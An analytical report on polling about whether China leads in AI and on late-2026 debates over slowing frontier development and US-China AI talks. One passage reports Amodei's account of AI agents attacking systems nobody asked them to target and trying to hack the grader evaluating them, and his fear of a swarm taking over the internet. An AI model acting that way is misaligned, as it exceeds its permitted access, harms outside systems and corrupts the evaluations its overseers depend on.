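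People in other countries were more inclined to choose China. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. Respondents in 11 of them, including close American allies such as Canada, Britain and France, put China ahead. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. In Germany only 23 percent thought the United States was ahead, according to Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes the results in the 11 countries as clear majorities, but a country can come first with less than half of the responses when people can answer "don't know".

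Americans already rated China's AI research slightly higher than their own country's in June 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 adults for *Artificial Intelligence*. Each person rated the AI research of one country, chosen at random, against that of other industrialised countries. Of those asked about the United States, 46 percent rated its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 52 percent of those asked about China. The difference in average ratings was small but statistically significant.

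### Why so many choose China

The Next Web suggests that the public has absorbed headlines about cheap, capable Chinese models. There were many such headlines, including SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026), which appeared ten weeks before Pew's survey. Nobody seems to have tested whether they changed people's minds, and two findings suggest that they aren't the whole explanation. The 2018 survey came when only about 1 percent of American news articles on AI used race language, more than six years before DeepSeek's R1. And in Pew's survey, 36 percent of people who use AI chatbots chose China, the same share as among other people, though chatbot users presumably follow AI news more closely.

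Americans may underrate their country's science in general. Zhang and Dafoe cite an older survey in which 45 percent of American scientists, but only 15 percent of the public, called the country's scientific achievements the best in the world. Someone with a low opinion of American science could give a pessimistic answer about American AI without having read anything about Chinese models.

Abroad, people's opinions of the two countries might influence their answers. Pew Research Center (2026) found that people in many countries now view China more positively than the United States. But Public First's results on trust don't fit this explanation well. Net trust (the share of people who trusted a country's models minus the share who distrusted them) was +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China. If people had chosen China because they liked it, they would probably have trusted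 its models more.

In the United States, 43 percent of Democrats told Pew that China was ahead, compared with 30 percent of Republicans. Some Democrats may have been expressing their opinion of the country under President Trump. Pew could check this by repeating the question under a Democratic president.

Politicians who warn that America is falling behind seem to assume that the warning makes people want to race. If so, the groups most convinced that China is ahead should care most about American leadership. Pew found the reverse:

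| Group | Say China is more advanced | Say US leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 43% | 34% |

These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show what any individual thinks, and party loyalty could explain both of a Republican's answers. A better test would be to tell some respondents how large the measured gap is and then ask everyone what the government should do. Zhang and Dafoe recommended this kind of research in 2019.

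### The 2018 experiment

Zhang and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, also tested whether messages about an AI race persuade people. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 of them to match the adult population by age, sex, race and education. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the foundation Good Ventures paid for the research.

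Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

- The "pro-nationalist" article said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
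- The article on the risks of an arms race said the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. Cooperation could mean joint research or common safety standards.

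On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (correlation −0.05). Of those who wanted cooperation, 29 percent also wanted more military investment.

Neither the article about staying ahead of China nor the one about common humanity had a detectable effect on either answer. Only the article with the Musk quotation changed opinion, by lowering support for military investment. The size of this effect is unclear because *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on the experiment, says that agreement fell by 27 percent, while the summary of the same study says it fell "slightly". Zhang and Dafoe may have meant 0.27 points on an answer scale. On another question they scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, and a change of 0.27 on that scale would be modest.

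It is also unclear why this article worked. Two of the articles warned of a catastrophic war but only one had an effect, so the warning alone can't explain it. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, or the appeal to humanity may have distracted readers from the danger. Zhang and Dafoe think people need someone to explain the trade-off between the two policies. They point out that readers of the Musk article were more likely to see the policies as alternatives, but the correlation in that group was still only −0.12.

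The experiment is only limited evidence that race messages don't persuade people, because the control group had also read about an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe tested whether a call to stay ahead adds anything once people have heard that a race is beginning, so they couldn't detect the effect of hearing about the race itself, which could have been large. The statements also concerned military spending, whereas companies and politicians now cite China mainly to argue against regulation and delay. And the survey took place four years before ChatGPT, when few people had used a chatbot like today's.

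The same respondents thought that very capable AI might be near, but most did not support building it. The median respondent gave a 54 percent chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, which is close to some definitions of AGI. Only 31 percent supported developing such machines, while 27 percent opposed it, and more people expected harm than benefit.

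### A newer experiment on safety and innovation

More recent experiments that vary the argument about China are hard to find. In the closest one, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In this conjoint experiment, people repeatedly chose between two invented proposals whose features varied at random. This lets researchers work out how much each feature affects people's choices without asking them directly.

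Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, about four times the effect of who was in charge or whether the proposal was national or international. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China the effect was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

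Respondents in the United States and China, the two countries supposedly racing, differed from those in most other countries on international rules for AI. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this with the two countries' strong positions in AI, which is plausible, but they didn't ask respondents whether competition was their reason.

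The experiment shows that Americans choose safety over innovation when nobody mentions a rival, but it didn't test whether they would still do so after reading that China would benefit from American caution. Researchers could test that by adding a warning about China to half of the proposals.

### How much does leading matter?

Several pollsters have asked about American leadership in AI, with results that look contradictory. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) says the public's answer to whether AI is a must-win contest is "a resounding yes". Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that voters would accept losing the lead. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre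 NORC in which competing with China ranked near the bottom of a list of goals. The questions explain most of the disagreement:

| Source | When and who | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2025, 2,000 adults | The importance of US leadership, from 0 to 10 | 37% answered 10, and 72% answered 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | The importance of US leadership, in words | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
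| Ortutay and Sanders | Published October 2026, US adults | The importance of several government goals | About 80% rated human control highly; slightly under half rated competing with China highly |
| Swartz | March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules, or more competitive American companies | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Swartz | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, or the lead over China | A majority chose stricter rules |

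RAND and Pew found similar results. Counting "somewhat important" answers along with stronger ones, 77 percent of Americans in Pew's survey thought leadership mattered, compared with 72 percent in RAND's. RAND's summary is enthusiastic and Pew's is more cautious mainly because they treat middling answers differently. RAND also found that 38 percent of people rated their concern about China becoming the world leader 10 out of 10.

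In RAND's survey, people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, even after RAND adjusted for age, sex and education, but they weren't more worried about China leading. RAND concludes that the desire for American leadership has more to do with the technology's promise, and the worry about China leading has more to do with rivalry with China in general. If so, people could want America to lead without accepting much of the race story. The survey can't establish this, because enthusiasm for AI might lead people to become familiar with it, rather than the reverse.

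RAND and Pew asked about leadership without naming a tradeoff, and most people will call a good thing important if they don't have to give anything up for it. Questions about safety have the same problem. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, but that figure doesn't measure how many would still support them if the standards slowed the American industry.

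Swartz's surveys are more informative because respondents had to choose between regulating AI and keeping America's lead. Swartz works for the polling company Change Research, whose 2025 survey also found majority support for keeping that lead and slowing China's progress. Many of the same voters must therefore have wanted both the lead and regulation, but preferred regulation when they had to choose. Even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it when the question mentioned China. But Swartz's article doesn't give the size of the majorities, so they may have been narrow.

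How a survey describes what voters would be giving up also matters. In the 2026 survey, voters accepted "potentially" ceding the lead, which many may have understood as a small risk of a temporary loss. None of these surveys asked whether voters would accept stricter rules if China might then gain a lasting military advantage. Support would probably be lower if they did, and higher if they mentioned that the best Chinese models were months behind.

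Some of the polls most favourable to regulation came from groups that want it. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. A poll reported by TIME in 2024 found that a large majority of voters, in both parties, were sceptical of racing China without rules at home. It came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. RAND, on the other side, advises the government on national security and paid for its survey partly with gifts from philanthropists.

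A sponsor can influence a poll by choosing the questions and which results to publish, but news organisations without an obvious stake have found similar attitudes. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. A Reuters/Ipsos poll the same week found that most voters wanted new AI regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). These results suggest that the race frame has not persuaded most people that the country has to hurry.

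### The public or the officials?

The public seems to accept the problem that the race frame describes much more than its remedy, which is faster development. Most Americans would prefer their country to lead, and many worry about China leading, but most also think AI is developing too fast and want stricter rules. Officials and companies propose that the country give up safeguards to stay ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls this a "Regulation Sacrifice", and Swartz's results suggest that most voters would refuse it.

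Officials appear more receptive. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". That is an exaggeration, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws. But Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, and he has held this view even though 67 percent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI.

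The difference between officials and the public may have less to do with persuasion than with who becomes an official. Pew found that American leadership mattered most to men, graduates and older people. It was extremely or very important to 56 percent of people aged 65 or over, but only 26 percent of those under 30. Members of Congress are mostly older men with degrees, so many of them might have favoured a race without any lobbying. Lundgren and Tallberg similarly found that respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than other people. These respondents still preferred safety, though, and they weren't officials.

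Republican voters are also more likely than Democrats to think American leadership is very important (54 percent compared with 34 percent). A Republican politician can therefore benefit from talking about beating China without changing any voter's mind.

The evidence also differs in kind. We know about officials from their speeches and decisions and from the accounts of people who dealt with them, but we know about the public from surveys. Officials can have private reasons for a decision, and voters can tell a pollster they would give up the lead without expecting to lose anything. A fairer comparison would give congressional staff and ordinary voters the same warning about China, include a control group that read nothing about a race, and then ask everyone about the same safety law.

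## July to December 2026: calls to slow down and talks between Washington and Beijing

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies argued for slowing AI development, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks about the risks of AI. Most Americans in this debate still treated AI as a race with China. Opponents of a slowdown said the United States had to protect its lead, while supporters said the lead gave it time to be careful.

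### The July letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

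In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that the signatories wanted governments to prepare ways to coordinate later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the letter much easier for executives to sign than the 2023 pause letter. Still, a government could one day use such tools to hold back the signatories' own products, so the letter is harder to dismiss as marketing than the 2023 extinction statement.

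Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that the employees wanted the government involved because no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Sam Altman said the same week that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. The signatories presumably asked for an international effort because an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

The government was already holding back some American models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So the Trump administration was willing to give up some speed. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow development, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

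### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Over the weekend of 12 September, Dario Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argued that extra time would now be useful because researchers could learn a great deal from current models.

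Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. By his account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

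His plan had three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complied.

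Training would continue throughout. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei's plan would let democracies slow down only by as much as they led projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei said he agreed with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expected the Chinese projects to take the safety risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if they avoided disaster, he wrote, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

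According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the call to slow down. Axios reported that Demis Hassabis also backed it ("AI leaders beg", December 2026). Amodei and Hassabis had previously given China as the reason they couldn't slow down, but Amodei was now using the American lead over China to work out how much slowing was safe.

### One lead, two conclusions

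Trump rejected the idea within days. He declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that America would continue to lead China "and all others" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump's instinct in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Trump and Amodei both want America to stay ahead. Trump treats the lead as a reason never to slow down, while Amodei thinks it gives America room to be more cautious. A larger lead can also allow more caution in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

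The problem with Trump's position is that no lead would ever be large enough to justify slowing down. He would advise a country to hurry whether it was one month ahead of a close rival or had a two-year lead to protect. Supporters could reply that nobody knows how large the real lead is, and that a few months might be decisive if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

Amodei's position has a different problem, because a slowdown limited to the size of the lead is no longer permitted once China catches up, even if the technology is most dangerous then. People who want to slow down therefore have a reason to widen the lead first. Amodei accepts this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes his third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". But those controls could make China's government less willing to cooperate, and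 Amodei needs its cooperation for any slowdown longer than the lead.

### Leading in what?

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining how that danger would arise. Different countries can lead in different uses of AI, so Bauschard asks what a particular advantage would let a country do, whether it works outside a test, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it would last beyond the next model release.

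Amodei gives the example of drones. To turn a better model into a drone fleet, a country has to find the minerals, make the parts, build the factories, train the soldiers and move the equipment to the war. China is strong in manufacturing whether or not its models lead, so having the best model might add less to its military power than Amodei suggests. America likewise can't turn a lead in models into a lead in drones without building a lot of factories.

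Hacking supports Amodei's argument better. An AI that finds and exploits software flaws needs computers and an internet connection, and it could be useful within days of finishing its training. Bauschard accepts that China would have a serious strategic advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect, counter or recover from. In 2026, measurements showed the United States ahead in hacking.

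Bauschard also argues that the September essay contradicts itself, because Amodei warns that humans may lose control of AI but assumes, when he discusses China, that AI will obey governments. This criticism is only partly fair. Amodei says that Chinese projects will risk losing control of AI, and that military domination could follow if they avoid this. But Bauschard is right that Amodei says little about how such powerful AI would change governments.

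A very large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. China's leaders might then see the lead that reassures Amodei as a reason to act before it was too late. This danger depends on their believing that AGI would bring lasting dominance, and so far they haven't acted as if they believe that.

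### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The visit ran from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the summit as having more pomp than substance. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

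The two governments published matching commitments on AI, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue".

The American name makes the talks sound more ambitious than they were. Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't show that the two governments had agreed to discuss AI far more capable than people. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi had accepted the new term too, but the State Council's text and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both use "AI".

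Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI" (November 2026), found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

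| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and an incident channel | Yes, in separate texts from each government |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails" (Trump); humans always involved in military decisions made with AI (Bessent) | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Not the agreement on military decisions |

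China's phrase about human control fits Bessent's claim but is much vaguer. A government could keep humans in control of AI in general and still disagree about what that requires of a particular weapon.

An incident channel could help if, for example, escaped AI agents attacked Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide whether Washington had sent them, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance. Amodei's third step would require both, and neither appears in the September commitments.

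The governments also seemed to want different amounts of cooperation. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused to go further. But China has an obvious interest in talks that might reduce the US lead or loosen US chip controls, so its warmer language is only weak evidence that it cares more about safety.

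### From a voluntary accord to proposed laws

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six American AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei welcomed the accord's support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but it let the companies decide the pace of development, which was his main concern.

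Karpf had already objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in first place could benefit from a slowdown that kept its rivals behind.

In November, Amodei answered part of this objection by asking Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and to give the government power to block risky training. He also proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without enough human oversight. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

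Amodei still opposed a general pause. He considered it neither possible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His essay about slowing down thus repeated the central claim of the race story. He also wrote of a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract employees and customers. He said that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, other companies often adopt it. But this pressure would do little to restrain a foreign government, which doesn't compete for the same recruits.

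David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules that restrain them, often to keep smaller competitors out. The charge has some basis, because a rich company can pay for audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new one. But the waiting period would most disadvantage whichever company had the strongest model, which in November was Anthropic, according to some rankings. Congress could reduce the danger of capture by letting people outside the industry write the rules and by applying them only to the most capable models.

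### What would happen to the gap if America slowed down?

In most estimates for 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones, which is less than the year or two of delay Amodei wanted. But tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argued on 1 December that the current gap can't show how long American companies could slow down without losing their lead. Some Chinese progress depends on American work, so a slowdown in America might also slow China.

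They divide Chinese capabilities into two kinds. Homegrown capabilities come from China's own chips, researchers and data. The rest come from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning employees, and American models that Chinese engineers use in their work.

A simple calculation shows why the division matters. Suppose half of China's progress is homegrown and continues as usual, while the other half speeds up or slows down with American progress. If American companies work at half speed, Chinese companies will work at three quarters of theirs, and the gap will close by a quarter of a month each month. A six-month lead would last 24 months. In that time American companies would make 12 months of progress, so they would have gained 12 months for safety work. If all of China's progress were homegrown, the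 lead would last only 12 months and they would gain just six. In general:

months gained = lead in months ÷ homegrown share

| Homegrown share of Chinese progress | Months gained with a 4-month lead | Months gained with an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 8 |
| One half | 8 | 16 |
| One quarter | 16 | 32 |

With an eight-month lead, America could gain a year by slowing down if two thirds of Chinese progress were homegrown, and two years if one third were. With a four-month lead, the homegrown share would have to be half as large for America to gain the same amount of time. In each case, the slowdown would use up the entire lead.

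Nobody knows how much of China's AI progress is homegrown. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts don't consider this the only explanation for the progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that labs with little computing power stay competitive through efficiency. If efficiency explains most of China's progress, then most of it is homegrown, and a slowdown would gain less time.

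The calculation also slightly overstates how effective an American slowdown would be. A company six months behind can keep learning from existing American models, even if no better ones appear. Distillation would probably become less useful only as Chinese models caught up. They might then struggle to pull ahead, but the American lead would already be gone. Smuggled chips and returning engineers would also remain useful during a slowdown.

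For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer want the United States to pay particular attention to distillation, which they think matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix. Companies could block suspicious accounts or keep their best models private. But keeping models private would also deny ordinary customers the benefits, and it wouldn't make development safer if companies continued at full speed internally.

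Some analysts attribute the wider gap of late 2026 to American laboratories' growing use of AI in their own research, which Amodei's speed limits would restrain. If these analysts are right, American companies also can't assume that the gap would keep growing, or even stay the same, once the limits took effect.

### Does race talk create the race?

Talk of a race could be self-fulfilling. If an American president says his country must win, Chinese officials may take this as a plan to dominate them and speed up their own programme. Americans may then cite the Chinese programme as proof that the race was real. International relations scholars call a similar problem the security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides are likely to disagree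 about who is ahead. This difficulty may make public statements more important.

The American half of this loop is well documented. In 2017 Altman claimed that China had an AGI project, which intelligence officials couldn't find. Since then, Americans have cited Chinese ambitions, real and imagined, to justify chip controls, military contracts and faster construction.

Evidence for the Chinese half is thinner. One example is the participant in Shanghai who said that Trump's AI Action Plan had made things harder for Chinese advocates of safety rules. In September 2026, Chinese experts said that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop shared the aim of containing China and preserving American technological dominance, according to Sputnik International's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with its own reasons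 to publicise such criticism, and a few experts don't speak for Xi. But if China's leaders share this view, they could see even an American proposal for restraint as hostile.

The best evidence against a strong version of the theory is that China has heard American race talk for nine years without obviously starting a race to AGI. Its five-year plan barely mentions AGI, and it has turned down American chips that would have helped its laboratories. Its drive to make its own chips looks like a reaction to American export controls more than to speeches. Race talk may have contributed indirectly by helping Americans justify the controls.

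The talks also suggest that hostile language doesn't make cooperation impossible. Xi arrived in Washington nine days after news reports of Trump's slogan about winning AI, and the two governments still agreed on a dialogue. Perhaps both treat such slogans as domestic politics, or perhaps fear of a race gave them a reason to talk. Race talk could still have weakened the agreement, but a single summit isn't enough evidence to tell.

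Researchers could look for stronger evidence by checking whether Chinese budgets and official documents show more spending on AGI, or more references to it, after American speeches that come without new restrictions. Interviews with Chinese officials would also help, if they were willing to speak openly about their fears.

It also matters whether China is misreading the United States. The experts who saw containment in both American camps were partly right, since Amodei says he wants to preserve the American lead and keep the chip controls. An incident channel and regular talks could correct some misunderstandings between the two governments, but if they understand each other and want incompatible things, more careful language won't be enough, and at least one of them will have to change its goals.
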